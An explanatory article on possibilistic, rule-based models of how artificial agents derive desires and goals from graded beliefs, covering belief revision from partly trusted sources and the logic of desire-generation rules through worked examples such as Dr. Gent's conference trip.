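# How agents generate desires from beliefs: rule-based models of mental states

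## Where an agent's goals come from

In artificial intelligence, an agent is a program (or, in the theory, an idealised person) that acts in some environment without anyone directing each step. A rule-based model of mental states describes such an agent only by its beliefs and a set of rules that determine what it comes to desire given those beliefs. Célia da Costa Pereira and Andrea Tettamanzi gave the fullest model of this kind in *Belief-Goal Relationships in Possibilistic Goal Generation* (2010), and returned to it in 2014 to reduce the computation it needs. They model how an agent gets its goals, a step that most work on artificial agents skips.

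A planning program receives descriptions of the current state and the desired state, along with a set of possible actions, and searches for a sequence of actions that leads from the first state to the second. Thomason (2000) pointed out in *Desires and Defaults* that the goal is given as part of the problem, and that the program never drops it as not worth pursuing. People often drop goals for this reason. In Thomason's example, a traveller planning a long-awaited holiday starts with a definite itinerary, works out the money and the schedule, finds that the fares are too high and that travelling would take up too much of the holiday, and cuts some places from the list. A program with the original itinerary as its goal could only return the expensive plan or fail.

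Fixing an agent's goals beforehand works where a designer can list every goal the agent will ever need. da Costa Pereira and Tettamanzi, in *Syntactic Possibilistic Goal Generation* (2014), think that few domains allow this. One reason may be that many ordinary desires depend on what the agent believes. Wassel and Thomason give examples in *Towards a formalization of the formation and practicalization of goals*. If the airports in Chicago are closed, a traveller doesn't want to be in Chicago. If the only problem is that there are no flights to Chicago, she wants to go by bus or train. They also imagine a robot designed to look for a charger whenever its battery falls below half. When the battery is at 90 per cent and the robot is beside a charging station with nothing else to do, it has no reason to recharge, though recharging would be sensible. A conditional desire to recharge whenever the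 battery is not full, with a priority that grows as the charge falls, covers both this case and a low battery.

Wassel and Thomason divide the process that leads from desires to action into three steps. Desires and perceived opportunities produce provisional goals, planning finds ways to reach them, and evaluation selects the plans that deserve commitment. They describe the literature on planning as enormous and that on evaluation as substantial, but say that goal formation has received little attention. In *From Desires, Obligations and Norms to Goals*, Dignum, Kinny and Sonenberg (2002) attribute this neglect to the fact that most models include either desires or goals but not both, and so cannot represent how desires become goals.

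### Beliefs, desires, goals and intentions

Keep the traveller, and suppose that she has two weeks of leave and would love to see both Athens and Oslo.

Her beliefs are what she takes to be true: that she has the two weeks, and that her savings will pay for one of the trips but not both. Her desires are the states of affairs she would find satisfying. She can rationally desire Athens, Oslo and an untouched bank account all at once, even though she knows she can't have them together. A goal is a desire she has chosen to pursue after checking it against her beliefs, so her goals must be compatible with each other. Suppose she chooses Athens.

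An intention adds commitment. Once she intends to go to Athens in June, she works out how to get there, turns down an invitation to a June wedding without reconsidering her whole summer, and makes her other plans assuming she will be away. *Plans and Resource-Bounded Practical Reasoning* (Bratman, Israel and Pollack, 1988) gives intentions these roles because reasoning takes time. The longer an agent deliberates, the more likely the world is to change in the meantime, and an agent that reopened every question at every moment would never get anything done.

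Beliefs take priority over desires when an agent reasons about what will happen. Thomason's hiker thinks that it will rain and that rain will make her wet, but she would rather stay dry. She has to conclude that she will get wet. Concluding otherwise because she would dislike it is wishful thinking, and a formal model needs a way to block it.

Terminology varies between authors. Thomason calls the raw desires "wishes" and those that survive as practical goals "wants", while other writers use "goal" for things that may still conflict. In what follows, a desire may conflict with other desires or with the facts, but goals must be consistent with each other and with the facts.

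### Possible worlds, and ranking them

The model describes states of affairs using a finite list of basic propositions, each of which is either true or false. The traveller example needs only two, *a* ("she goes to Athens") and *s* ("she keeps her savings"). Formulas combine these with the usual logical connectives. ¬*a* means that she doesn't go, *a* ∧ *s* means that she goes and keeps her savings, and *a* ∨ *s* means that at least one of the two holds. The conditional *a* ⊃ ¬*s* ("if she goes, she doesn't keep her savings") is shorthand for ¬*a* ∨ ¬*s*, so it is true whenever she doesn't go.

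A possible world is an assignment of true or false to every basic proposition, so two propositions give four worlds. The assignment determines the truth of every formula in that world.

| World | *a* (Athens) | *s* (savings kept) | *a* ⊃ ¬*s* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | true | true | false |
| 2 | true | false | true |
| 3 | false | true | true |
| 4 | false | false | true |

Each formula therefore corresponds to the set of worlds in which it is true. If the traveller learns that the trip will eat up her savings, world 1 drops out and the other three remain. The more an agent learns, the fewer worlds it still considers possible. The model also lets a world be more or less possible, which is how beliefs come to have degrees. The number of worlds doubles with every added proposition, so eight propositions give 256 worlds. The logic treats a proposition about yesterday the same way as one about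 next month, and da Costa Pereira and Tettamanzi left an explicit treatment of time for later work.

Desires are defined over the same worlds. Each world has a qualitative utility, a number from 0 for the least satisfying worlds to 1 for the most satisfying. The utility is called qualitative because the numbers only rank the worlds.

A ranking of outcomes doesn't show how much better one is than another. Suppose the traveller prefers Athens to a week at the lake, and the lake to staying at home. She can either take the lake for certain or toss a coin, going to Athens on heads and staying at home on tails. If Athens, the lake and home are worth 1, 0.6 and 0, the toss is worth 0.5 on average and she should take the lake. If they are worth 1, 0.3 and 0, she should toss the coin. The ranking is the same in both cases, so it can't settle the choice alone. The choice also depends on the sizes of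 the gaps between outcomes, which the utilities of standard decision theory represent.

Measured utilities are hard to obtain, which is one reason to use a weaker representation. Wellman and Doyle argue in *Preferential Semantics for Goals* that goals, as planning programs use them, are too limited a basis for choosing actions, and that decision-theoretic utilities are a better one but lack many of the computational advantages of goals. A ranking of worlds falls somewhere between the two. It still involves some assumptions about the numbers, because the model also compares degrees of desire with degrees of belief, which requires more than an order among outcomes.

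### The mental state as a pair

An agent's mental state is a pair ⟨π, R⟩. The possibility distribution π assigns each world a number from 0 to 1 for how compatible that world is with what the agent knows, and it determines all of the agent's beliefs. R is a set of desire-generation rules, each of the form "to the degree that the agent believes β and desires ψ, it desires φ". According to da Costa Pereira and Tettamanzi, this pair describes the agent's state completely. Their 2014 version replaces π with a finite list of formulas, each with a degree of certainty. The list is equivalent to π as a description of belief and far easier to store.

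From the pair, the agent gets to action along the following path:

1. Information arrives from outside, from sources that the agent trusts more or less, and changes its beliefs.
2. The agent applies its rules to its beliefs. The result is a qualitative utility for every world, and with it a set of desires. The authors call this step deliberation.
3. The agent selects its goals from among those desires, looking again at its beliefs to see which desires have a chance of coming true.
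4. A planner, which the model leaves unspecified, looks for actions that achieve the goals.

In step 2, a belief can give the agent a new desire, while in step 3, a belief can block an existing desire without removing it.

The agent recomputes its desires from π and R instead of storing them in the pair or in a separate list that someone edits. The same pair always yields the same desires. In many other models, the designer specifies the utilities at the start. In *An integrated possibilistic framework for goal generation in cognitive agents*, da Costa Pereira and Tettamanzi (2010) single out as a distinguishing feature of their framework that utilities depend on the mental state instead of being supplied in advance.

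In a rule-based model, two agents can agree about every fact and still want different things because their rules differ. For example, two colleagues might have the same beliefs about a conference in another city, but only one has a rule that leads from "there is a conference on my subject" to "attend it". Only that colleague will want to go, and no further information about the conference may make the other want to go. Two agents with the same rules can differ in their desires only if their beliefs differ, and an agent whose rules stay fixed can lose a desire only if its beliefs change.

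A fair objection is that the model explains a desire by pointing to a belief and a rule, but doesn't explain the rule. da Costa Pereira and Tettamanzi implicitly acknowledge this by calling the rules the agent's "program", since someone has to write a program. But the designer no longer has to foresee each situation and write down the right goal for it. Whether that counts as an agent forming its own goals, or only as a more efficient way of giving it goals, probably depends on how general the rules are.

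### How the model came about

In *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason*, Bratman (1987) argued that rational action depends on intentions as well as the beliefs and desires that earlier accounts had relied on. An agent that forms an intention settles on some of its desires and is then reluctant to reconsider. Much of the work on belief-desire-intention (BDI) agents grew out of this idea and concentrated on what an agent does once it has a goal. Thomason (2000) addressed how the agent comes to have one. He wrote both beliefs and desires as default rules, whose conclusions the agent draws unless something stands against them, and gave beliefs precedence when the two conflict. *The BOID Architecture* (Broersen, Dastani and colleagues, 2001) adopted his treatment of belief and desire and added rules for obligations and intentions, with an order of priority among the kinds of rule to resolve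 conflicts.

The desire-generation rule descends directly from the goal adoption rule in van Riemsdijk's *Cognitive Agent Programming* (2006), which has one condition on beliefs and one on goals. An agent that believes it is at home and has the goal of being in New York adopts the goal of being at the airport. Van Riemsdijk allows these goals to conflict and concedes that one might as well call them desires. Her rules either apply fully or not at all. Other researchers had built agents whose beliefs and desires come in degrees, but da Costa Pereira and Tettamanzi found no account in that work of how the degrees arise. They had already complained, in *Goal Generation with Relevant and Trusted Beliefs* (2008), that researchers had studied belief change extensively but neglected goal change. Their 2010 model combines the two lines of work by using van Riemsdijk's form of rule and letting the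 strength of the conditions determine the strength of the resulting desire. The 2014 paper replaces the calculation over all possible worlds, which is infeasible for large problems, with one that works directly on lists of formulas.

### Dr. Gent's conference paper

da Costa Pereira and Tettamanzi illustrate their model with a single story, which they set in Lisbon in 2010 and moved to Prague for the 2014 paper. Dr. A. Gent has submitted a paper to a conference on artificial intelligence. His co-author, I. M. Flaky, has promised to travel to Lisbon and present it if the organisers accept it. Dr. Gent badly wants to see the paper published. That means paying the registration fee, for himself or for Flaky, and being ready to go himself if Flaky drops out.

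He has three rules. If he believes that the paper is accepted, he desires to pay the registration. If he believes that it is accepted and that Flaky is unavailable, he desires to go and present it. If he believes that it is accepted and desires to present it, he desires to have a plane ticket and a hotel room. The third rule has a desire as one of its conditions, so his desire for a ticket depends on his desire to present, which depends on what he believes about Flaky.

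He also starts with some general beliefs. If the hotels are full, he won't get a room. If the planes are fully booked, he most likely won't get a ticket, though he might still get one from the waiting list. The organisers won't let anybody present a paper unless they have accepted it and someone has paid.

The programme chair, whom Dr. Gent trusts completely, then writes that the paper is accepted. Soon afterwards Flaky rushes into Dr. Gent's office to say that he can't go to Lisbon after all. Dr. Gent only partly believes him, since Flaky is known for changing his mind. A few weeks later a colleague says that another colleague heard from someone on the organising committee that every hotel in Lisbon is full. Dr. Gent doesn't put much faith in this, but he takes note of it.

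Before the chair's message, none of the three rules gave the agent a reason to desire anything. After it, he desires to register, and after Flaky's visit he also desires, somewhat less firmly, to present the paper and to have the ticket and room that go with it. If Flaky came back and convinced him that the trip was going ahead after all, he would lose the desire to present, and with it the desire for the ticket and room. None of his rules mentions full hotels, so the rumour about the hotels doesn't change how much he wants the room. It matters only when he considers which of his desires he can still hope to fulfil.

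## The belief part: degrees of certainty and how they change

Dr. Gent believes the programme chair completely, Flaky mostly and the rumour about the hotels hardly at all. His possibility distribution π represents all three attitudes. It gives 0 to worlds he is certain are not the real one and 1 to worlds that nothing he knows counts against. Worlds with values in between would surprise him to some degree, and lower values mean greater surprise. Several worlds can have the value 1, and at least one must. The requirement that at least one does, called normalisation, ensures that his beliefs are consistent, because some world then fits everything he believes.

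### From worlds to degrees of belief

The possibility of a formula φ, written Π(φ), is the value of the most possible world in which φ is true. Its necessity, N(φ), is one minus the possibility of its negation, so φ is necessary to the extent that the worlds without it are impossible. The agent's degree of belief is this necessity:

B(φ) = N(φ) = 1 − Π(¬φ)

(Desires need a further measure, guaranteed possibility, which takes the lowest value in a set of worlds instead of the highest.)

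Suppose the traveller wonders whether the museum in Athens will be open (*m*) and whether there will be a strike (*k*). The values below come from *Hybrid Possibilistic Conditioning for Revision under Weighted Inputs* (Benferhat, da Costa Pereira and Tettamanzi, 2012), which gives them without a scenario.

| World | *m* (museum open) | *k* (strike) | π |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | true | true | 1 |
| 2 | true | false | 1 |
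| 3 | false | true | 0.7 |
| 4 | false | false | 0.5 |

The museum is closed in worlds 3 and 4, and the more possible of these has the value 0.7, so B(*m*) = 1 − 0.7 = 0.3. She has no view about the strike, because world 1, which has a strike, and world 2, which does not, are both fully possible. B(*k*) and B(¬*k*) are therefore both 0.

An agent can't believe both φ and ¬φ to a degree above zero, though it may believe neither. If B(φ) is above zero, every world in which φ is false has a value below 1. Normalisation requires some world to have the value 1, so φ must be true in that world. Then Π(φ) = 1 and B(¬φ) = 0.

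Probabilities have no counterpart to believing neither, because the probabilities of a strike and of no strike must add up to 1. *A Syntactic Possibilistic Belief Change Operator* (da Costa Pereira and Tettamanzi, 2014) objects that a plain probabilistic representation confuses randomness with lack of knowledge. An agent that gives the strike a probability of 0.5 could be ignorant, or could know that the chances are even. But the traveller's degrees of belief don't distinguish these cases either, which weakens the objection. If she knows a coin is fair, heads and tails are both fully possible, so her degree of belief in each is 0, just as it is for the strike. Possibility theory does let her record ignorance without making up a number for it.

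### Uncertainty and partial truth

Degrees of belief are easy to confuse with degrees of truth. If an observer can see that a bottle is half full, the sentence "the bottle is full" is about half true, and the observer has no uncertainty about it. If the bottle is opaque and either full or empty, the sentence is completely true or false, but the observer doesn't know which. *Possibility theory, probability theory and multiple-valued logics* traces a long-running controversy in artificial intelligence to this confusion.

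The degree of truth of a compound statement depends only on the degrees of truth of its parts. Degrees of belief work this way for "and", since B(φ ∧ ψ) is the smaller of B(φ) and B(ψ), but not for "or". The traveller believes *k* to degree 0 and ¬*k* to degree 0, yet she believes *k* ∨ ¬*k* to degree 1. She believes *k* ∨ *k* to degree 0, because it is equivalent to *k*. Since two parts believed to degree 0 can give either 1 or 0, the degree of belief in an "or" statement can't be computed from the degrees of belief in its parts alone.

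da Costa Pereira and Tettamanzi started out on the other side of this line. In their 2008 model, beliefs formed a fuzzy set, meaning a set to which things can belong partially. The agent had a number for each basic proposition, and its belief in the negation was one minus that number. An agent that had heard nothing about a strike and gave it 0 was therefore certain that there would be none. Giving it 0.5 would make the agent half believe in the strike and half believe against it, which isn't ignorance either. The model also allowed messages only about single propositions and their negations. da Costa Pereira and Tettamanzi (2008), in *Goal generation and adoption from partially trusted beliefs*, lifted that restriction in the same year. The trouble with ignorance is probably the main reason to have moved to possibility distributions by 2010, since it disappears as soon as belief is a necessity.

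### A list of formulas in place of the worlds

Dr. Gent's story has eight basic propositions and so 256 worlds. His belief base, which da Costa Pereira and Tettamanzi write out in full, has six entries:

| Formula | Certainty |
|---|---|
| The paper is accepted (*a*) | 1 |
| If the hotels are full (*f*), he has no room (¬*h*) | 1 |
| If he presents the paper (*p*), it is accepted and the fee is paid (*a* ∧ *r*) | 1 |
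| If the planes are fully booked (*b*), he has no ticket (¬*t*) | 0.9 |
| Flaky is unavailable (*q*) | 0.75 |
| The hotels are full (*f*) | 0.2 |

The list gives each world a value equal to 1 minus the highest certainty among the listed formulas that are false in that world. A world in which Flaky is available and everything else on the list is true has a value of 1 − 0.75 = 0.25. A world in which every formula on the list is true has a value of 1.

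The list also determines degrees of belief. B(φ) is the highest level α at which the formulas with certainty α or more together entail φ, so a conclusion is as certain as the least certain premise it needs. Dr. Gent's list has no entry for "no hotel room", but full hotels (0.2) and the conditional about full hotels (1) together entail it, so he believes it to degree 0.2.

As long as the formulas in the list are consistent with each other, the two routes always agree.

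### Hearing something from a partly trusted source

A message consists of a formula φ and a number τ, the degree to which the agent trusts the source. Da Costa Pereira and Tettamanzi define the new value of each world as follows:

| Kind of world | New value |
|---|---|
| φ is true, and the agent was not certain of ¬φ | π divided by Π(φ) |
| φ is true, and the agent was certain of ¬φ | 1 |
| φ is false | π or 1 − τ, whichever is smaller |

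The bottom row caps the value of every world in which the message is false at 1 − τ, so a fully trusted source rules those worlds out and a source trusted to degree 0.2 barely lowers them. The division in the top row matters only if the agent believed ¬φ to some degree. In that case every φ-world had a value below 1, and the division raises them all in proportion until the best one reaches 1. If the agent was certain of ¬φ, all the φ-worlds had a value of 0 and scaling cannot raise them, so the middle row resets them all to 1.

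With τ = 1 and no reset, this is the product form of conditioning that Dubois and Prade (1996) describe in *Belief Revision with Uncertain Inputs in the Possibilistic Setting*. It resembles how Bayesians condition a probability on evidence.

Dr. Gent starts with no beliefs, so all 256 worlds have the value 1. He first takes in the three conditionals from his list, as if a source had told him each one. None of the news that follows contradicts his beliefs, so only the cap has any effect. The chair's message (τ = 1) reduces every world without an acceptance to 0. Flaky's visit (τ = 0.75) caps the worlds in which Flaky is available at 0.25, and the rumour (τ = 0.2) caps the worlds with free hotel rooms at 0.8. For each kind of world in which the paper is accepted, the table gives the highest value.

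| | After the chair | After Flaky | After the rumour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flaky unavailable, hotels full | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Flaky unavailable, rooms free | 1 | 1 | 0.8 |
| Flaky available, hotels full | 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Flaky available, rooms free | 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

The best world without an acceptance has value 0, so B(*a*) = 1. The best world with Flaky available has value 0.25, so B(*q*) = 0.75. The best world with rooms free has value 0.8, so B(*f*) = 0.2. Each degree of belief equals the trust in the source because Dr. Gent had no prior opinion on any of these matters.

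If ten more colleagues repeat the rumour, each trusted to degree 0.2, B(*f*) stays at 0.2. Under the 2008 rule, each report raised the degree of belief by a fifth of its remaining distance from 1, so ten reports would have taken an agent from 0 to about 0.89. The new rule is better when all the gossip goes back to one person on the organising committee, but it would be worse if the ten colleagues had each telephoned a different hotel.

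### When the news contradicts a belief

Now suppose Flaky says he can go to Lisbon after all, and Dr. Gent again trusts him to degree 0.75. The best worlds where Flaky is available were at 0.25. Dividing by 0.25 raises them to 1, and the cap limits the worlds where he is unavailable to 0.25. Dr. Gent now believes to degree 0.75 that Flaky is available, which seems right.

But he has also forgotten the rumour. Both kinds of world with Flaky available now have the value 1, including the kind with free rooms, so B(*f*) = 0. His belief that full planes mean no ticket has dropped from 0.9 to 0.6, although Flaky said nothing about planes. In general, when a message contradicts something the agent believed to degree *c*, an unrelated belief of degree *c* or less disappears, and one of a higher degree β falls to 1 − (1 − β)/(1 − *c*). da Costa Pereira and Tettamanzi give an example in which an unrelated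 belief falls from 0.3 to 0.125. They argue that the division suits open-minded or insecure agents, who start to question their other beliefs when one turns out to be doubtful, and that the cap suits wary ones. They don't claim that the mixture fits every situation, and it doesn't fit this one very well, since Flaky's change of mind is evidence about Flaky and not about airlines.

Benferhat and colleagues treat the operator as one of a family of eight. One alternative raises only the best φ-worlds to 1 and leaves all other worlds unchanged. With that rule, Dr. Gent would keep his 0.9 certainty about the planes but would still lose his belief in the rumour.

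Members of this family also differ in what the number attached to a message means. The traveller believes to degree 0.5 that the museum will be open or there will be a strike. She then receives a message confirming this, with the number 0.2. If the number sets how strongly she should believe it afterwards, her belief must fall to 0.2. If the number measures trust in the source, her belief stays at 0.5, because a weak confirmation is no reason to become less sure. Da Costa Pereira and Tettamanzi's operator treats the number as trust in the source.

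Contradiction from a weak source is a more serious problem. In another of da Costa Pereira and Tettamanzi's examples, an agent believes ¬*p* to degree 0.6 and hears *p* from a source it trusts only to degree 0.2. Afterwards it believes *p* to degree 0.2 and ¬*p* not at all. The degree of trust affects only the cap, so the division removes the old belief however little the agent trusts the source, even if τ = 0. The 2008 model explicitly ruled out the τ = 0 case with a property called invariance, by which a completely untrusted source changes nothing.

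An agent can also lose beliefs it is certain of. If the chair wrote again to say that the acceptance was a mistake, the reset would apply, and Dr. Gent would believe only that his paper was not accepted. He would no longer believe even that there is no room when the hotels are full.

### Revising the list directly

The agent can make the same change directly on the belief base, without listing any worlds. It deletes every formula that it believed no more strongly than ¬φ, rescales the certainty of the rest with the equation above, and adds φ with certainty τ. It also adds "φ or ψ" for every old formula ψ, with ψ's old certainty. This last step keeps whatever the deleted formulas implied about the worlds in which φ is false. Da Costa Pereira and Tettamanzi prove that the revised base corresponds to the revised distribution.

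They also measured how much computation revision takes by feeding an empty base messages made of random formulas with random trust degrees, ten times for each size of language. Both the length of the list and the number of entailment checks per revision grew more slowly than the number of messages. The number of checks was roughly twice the number of basic propositions times the length of the list. Each check can still be slow, because deciding entailment in propositional logic is computationally hard.

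### The rationality postulates

The standard test for a rule of belief change is a set of eight postulates known as AGM, after Carlos Alchourrón, Peter Gärdenfors and David Makinson. Among other things, they require that the agent accepts the new information, stays consistent if that information is consistent, and only adds to its beliefs if the information does not conflict with them. Da Costa Pereira and Tettamanzi report a proof that their operator satisfies possibilistic versions of all eight. The original postulates concern a belief set, which either contains a given formula or does not. Dubois and Prade point out that possibilistic revision also revises the ordering of the worlds, so the result can be revised again when more information arrives.

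For messages with a degree attached, Benferhat and colleagues adapt the postulates into conditions on π:

- The new distribution is normalised.
- φ becomes fully possible, and ¬φ has a possibility of at most 1 − τ, so the agent believes φ at least to degree τ.
- The φ-worlds keep their order, and the other worlds never swap places, though they may become tied.
- If the agent already believed φ to some degree, the φ-worlds keep their values.
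- Impossible worlds stay impossible.

They list the last condition among those that all eight operators satisfy, but it holds only when the agent was not certain of ¬φ, because the reset violates it otherwise. None of the conditions compares τ with the strength of the belief that the message overturns, so an operator can satisfy the postulates and still let a rumour overturn a well-founded belief. The second condition comes close to requiring this, because making φ fully possible means giving up all belief in ¬φ.

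### Recent news, and trust from outside

The operator thus assumes that the latest message takes precedence. In *Changing One's Mind* (2011), da Costa Pereira, Tettamanzi and Villata criticise this assumption and say that the 2010 approach can't satisfactorily restore a belief when the news that displaced it turns out to be wrong. If the world hasn't changed, the order in which messages arrive has nothing to do with how reliable they are. In their alternative, the agent keeps every argument it has received. How far it accepts an argument is limited both by how far it trusts the source and by how far it rejects the strongest argument against it. If a later argument undermines the objection to an old belief, the old belief returns to a corresponding degree.

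The operator also needs a value of τ for every message, and nothing in the mental state produces one, so somebody has to choose it, as with Flaky's 0.75. In two later papers, da Costa Pereira, Tettamanzi and Villata try to fill this gap. *A Computational Model of Trust Based on Message Content and Source* derives trust from what a source's messages contain and from the agent's beliefs about whether the source can provide useful information. *A Belief-Based Approach to Measuring Message Acceptability* computes a degree of acceptance that can serve as the weight of a message in a possibilistic operator. That degree depends partly on the agent's own goals. The original model protects against wishful thinking by letting beliefs influence desires and goals but not the reverse, so an agent that weighed its messages this way would need some other protection.

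## The rules that turn beliefs into desires

Dr. Gent's beliefs alone give him nothing to aim at. An agent with the same beliefs and no rules would know that the paper was in and that Flaky had probably dropped out, and would have no reason to do anything about either. The reasons come from the other half of the mental state, the set R of desire-generation rules. Da Costa Pereira and Tettamanzi write a rule in one of two forms:

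- conditional: β, ψ ⇒ φ
- unconditional: α ⇒ φ

(Their arrow also has a superscript + and a subscript D.) The comma separates what the agent has to believe, β, from what it has to desire, ψ. Under the conditional form, the agent's desire for each world where φ holds is at least as strong as its belief in β or its desire for ψ, whichever is weaker. For example, an agent that believes β to degree 0.75 and desires ψ to degree 0.4 desires φ to at least degree 0.4. In the unconditional form, a number α above 0 and no higher than 1 replaces both conditions, and the agent's desire for each world where φ holds is at least α, whatever it believes.

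"At least" means that a rule sets a minimum utility for the φ-worlds. Other rules can raise the utility of these worlds, but no rule can lower it. An aversion therefore has to take the form of a desire for the opposite. For example, an agent that hates getting wet has a rule for staying dry.

Only the unconditional form has its own degree, which can be awkward. For example, a robot should want to recharge slightly when its battery is at 90 per cent and strongly when it is at 10 per cent. A rule whose only condition is the belief "the battery is not full" can't produce this difference, because the robot is certain of this in both cases and so desires to recharge to degree 1 in both. Adding desire conditions can solve this. The robot could have an unconditional desire of degree 0.2 to keep its battery topped up and another of degree 1 to keep running. One rule would then generate a desire to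 recharge from the belief "the battery is not full" and the desire to stay topped up, and another would generate it from the belief "the battery is nearly empty" and the desire to keep running. The robot would desire to recharge to degree 0.2 at 90 per cent and to degree 1 at 10 per cent.

Dr. Gent has three rules, all of them conditional:

| Rule | Form | What he desires, and on what conditions |
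|---|---|---|
| R1 | *a*, *p* ⇒ *t* ∧ *h* | a ticket and a room, if he believes the paper is accepted and desires to present it |
| R2 | *a* ∧ *q*, – ⇒ *p* | to present the paper, if he believes it is accepted and Flaky is unavailable |
| R3 | *a*, – ⇒ *r* | to pay the registration, if he believes the paper is accepted |

The dash marks an empty desire condition, for which the 2010 and 2014 papers use different symbols. Publication is Dr. Gent's great desire in the story, but it isn't in any of the rules, and the language has no proposition for it. The rules link acceptance directly to what he must do or have for the paper to be published.

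### Why the arrow is not "if-then"

Da Costa Pereira and Tettamanzi warn in the 2014 paper that the arrow in their rules is not the implication of ordinary logic, where *a* ⊃ *r* is equivalent to its contrapositive, ¬*r* ⊃ ¬*a*. Taking the contrapositive of R3 gives the absurd rule that if Dr. Gent believes nobody has paid the fee, he desires that the organisers reject his paper. If the belief and the desire also swap places, the result is wishful thinking: if he doesn't desire to pay, he believes that the paper is not accepted. A rule is more like an instruction than a statement. It works in one direction only and is neither true nor false.

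R3 also differs from a desire that a conditional be true. Suppose Dr. Gent desired *a* ⊃ *r* to degree 1. Every world in which that formula is true would then have utility 1, including all the worlds in which the organisers reject the paper, so a rejection would satisfy his desire.

The arrow also doesn't support reasoning by cases. Suppose we add two rules about the slides for the talk. If Flaky is unavailable, Dr. Gent wants the slides finished because he will need them himself. If Flaky is available, Dr. Gent wants them finished because Flaky will need them. He should want the slides finished either way, and in ordinary logic this would follow from the two conditionals. But before Flaky's visit he believes neither *q* nor ¬*q* to any degree, so neither rule has any effect and he doesn't desire the slides at all. After the visit he believes *q* to degree 0.75 and desires the slides to degree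 0.75, although Flaky told him nothing that bears on whether they should be ready. A designer who notices the problem can avoid it by writing a single rule with the condition *q* ∨ ¬*q*, which every agent believes to degree 1.

### Which inferences should a desire component allow?

Makinson and van der Torre developed input/output logic for processes that resemble inference but don't automatically include their inputs in their outputs and can't run backwards. The logic treats a rule as a pair (*c*, *x*), where the input *c* produces the output *x*. Broersen, Dastani and van der Torre (2005) applied it to agents in *Beliefs, Obligations, Intentions, and Desires as Components in an Agent Architecture*. They treat each attitude as a component with its own rules. They list seven patterns of inference, and the designer chooses which ones each component obeys. The last column below follows from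 the definitions of B and J, if *c* counts as an input when the agent fully believes it and *x* as an output when the agent fully desires it.

| Pattern | From | To | Do the possibilistic rules obey it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strengthening the input | (*c*, *x*), where *d* entails *c* | (*d*, *x*) | yes |
| Weakening the output | (*c*, *x*), where *x* entails *y* | (*c*, *y*) | no |
| Conjunction of outputs | (*c*, *x*) and (*c*, *y*) | (*c*, *x* ∧ *y*) | yes |
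| Disjunction of inputs | (*c* ∧ *d*, *x*) and (*c* ∧ ¬*d*, *x*) | (*c*, *x*) | no |
| Cumulative transitivity | (*c*, *x*) and (*c* ∧ *x*, *y*) | (*c*, *y*) | only if *x* is a desire condition |
| Transitivity | (*c*, *x*) and (*x*, *y*) | (*c*, *y*) | only if *x* is a desire condition |
| Identity | no rule needed | (*c*, *c*) | no |

Strengthening the input is usually harmless. If Dr. Gent wants to pay when the paper is accepted, he also wants to pay when it is accepted and it is raining in Lisbon. It causes trouble when the added detail is a reason against the desire. Someone who wants to swim when the sun is out may not want to when the sun is out and there are jellyfish in the bay. Adding a second possibilistic rule can't make this exception, because the swimmer still believes that the sun is out and the original rule keeps its full strength. The designer could change the condition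 to "the sun is out and there are no jellyfish", but then the swimmer has to believe that there are no jellyfish before wanting to swim, and having heard nothing about them isn't enough. More generally, a new belief never weakens a desire in this model as long as the agent keeps all its old beliefs.

If weakening the output held, a traveller who wanted to see Athens would also want to see Athens or lose her passport. The model avoids this because J rates a formula by the worst world in which it is true, and some worlds in which she loses her passport are bad. But the model also blocks inferences that seem reasonable. Dr. Gent desires *t* ∧ *h*, a ticket and a room, to degree 0.75, and the ticket alone to degree 0. A further rule leading from the desire for a ticket to the desire to ring a travel agent would have no effect, because its condition is *t* and he desires *t* ∧ *h*. Whoever writes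 the rules therefore has to match the desire conditions carefully to the outputs of earlier rules.

Conjunction is doubtful for everyday desires, since a guest who would like coffee and would like tea may not want both. Conjunction still holds in the model, because the rule for coffee makes every world with coffee desirable, including those with both drinks.

The disjunction pattern is the reasoning by cases that failed for the slides. Broersen and colleagues say that people usually regard its conclusions as reasonable, but that designers seldom implement it because generating the cases is complex. They also raise a version that crosses components, in which an agent desires *x* if *c* is true and has an obligation to bring about *x* if *c* is false. If the agent knows nothing about *c*, it has a motive for *x* only if the loop that connects the components can also reason by cases.

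The two transitivity patterns let an agent use outputs as new inputs. Dr. Gent's rules depend on this, since R2 produces the desire to present, which R1 then uses to produce the desire for a ticket and a room. R1 also requires the belief that the paper is accepted, so the chain is an example of cumulative transitivity. If R1 required only the desire to present, the chain would be an example of plain transitivity.

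Keeping the two conditions separate guards against wishful thinking. Suppose a rule makes Dr. Gent want to tell the hotel when he will arrive if he *believes* that he has a room. Wanting a room doesn't trigger this rule, so he won't write to a hotel about a booking he only wishes he had. In the BOID architecture, by contrast, the outputs of the desire component go back into the belief component, where they can lead to further beliefs. An agent built this way needs another safeguard against wishful thinking, so in BOID beliefs override desires when the two conflict.

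Identity suits a belief component, because an agent's beliefs should include what it has observed, but it makes no sense for a desire component, because the agent would then desire whatever it believes. In Broersen and colleagues' example, a person wants to go to the dentist and believes that going will hurt, but doesn't want the pain. A desire component that obeyed identity would turn that belief into a desire for pain. Likewise, Dr. Gent would want the hotels in Lisbon to be full if he believed they were.

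Makinson and van der Torre concentrate on eight combinations of these patterns. All eight include strengthening the input, weakening the output and conjunction, but they differ in whether they include reasoning by cases, cumulative transitivity and identity. The possibilistic rules match none of the eight because they reject weakening the output. They also don't fit the components that Broersen and colleagues describe, since Broersen and colleagues prove that conjunction and weakening always hold for those components. Results about either kind of system may therefore not hold for the possibilistic rules.

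### What other rule languages can express

Van Riemsdijk's goal adoption rules also have two conditions on the left and an ordinary formula on the right, but the conditions are of a different kind. In a possibilistic rule, each condition is a formula about the world, so the belief condition can be ¬*q* but can't be "the agent does not believe *q*". Van Riemsdijk's conditions are statements about the agent, such as "it believes *q*" or "it has the goal *p*", and can include negations and conjunctions of these.

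Her rules can therefore test for the absence of a belief or a goal. The possibilistic language can't express a sensible rule such as "If Dr. Gent believes neither that Flaky is available nor that he is unavailable, he desires to ring him." Another of van Riemsdijk's examples is a thirsty agent that should want coffee or tea but not both. It adopts the goal of coffee if it doesn't have the goal of tea, and the goal of tea if it doesn't have the goal of coffee. The nearest possibilistic version uses "desires not to have tea" as the condition for coffee, and "desires not to have coffee" as the condition for tea. The agent has neither of those desires to begin with, so neither rule applies and it adopts neither goal.

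Conditions of this kind can allow more than one outcome, though. Van Riemsdijk's two rules produce two acceptable sets of goals, one with coffee and one with tea, and the agent needs some other way to choose between them. The possibilistic rules always produce a single assignment of utilities.

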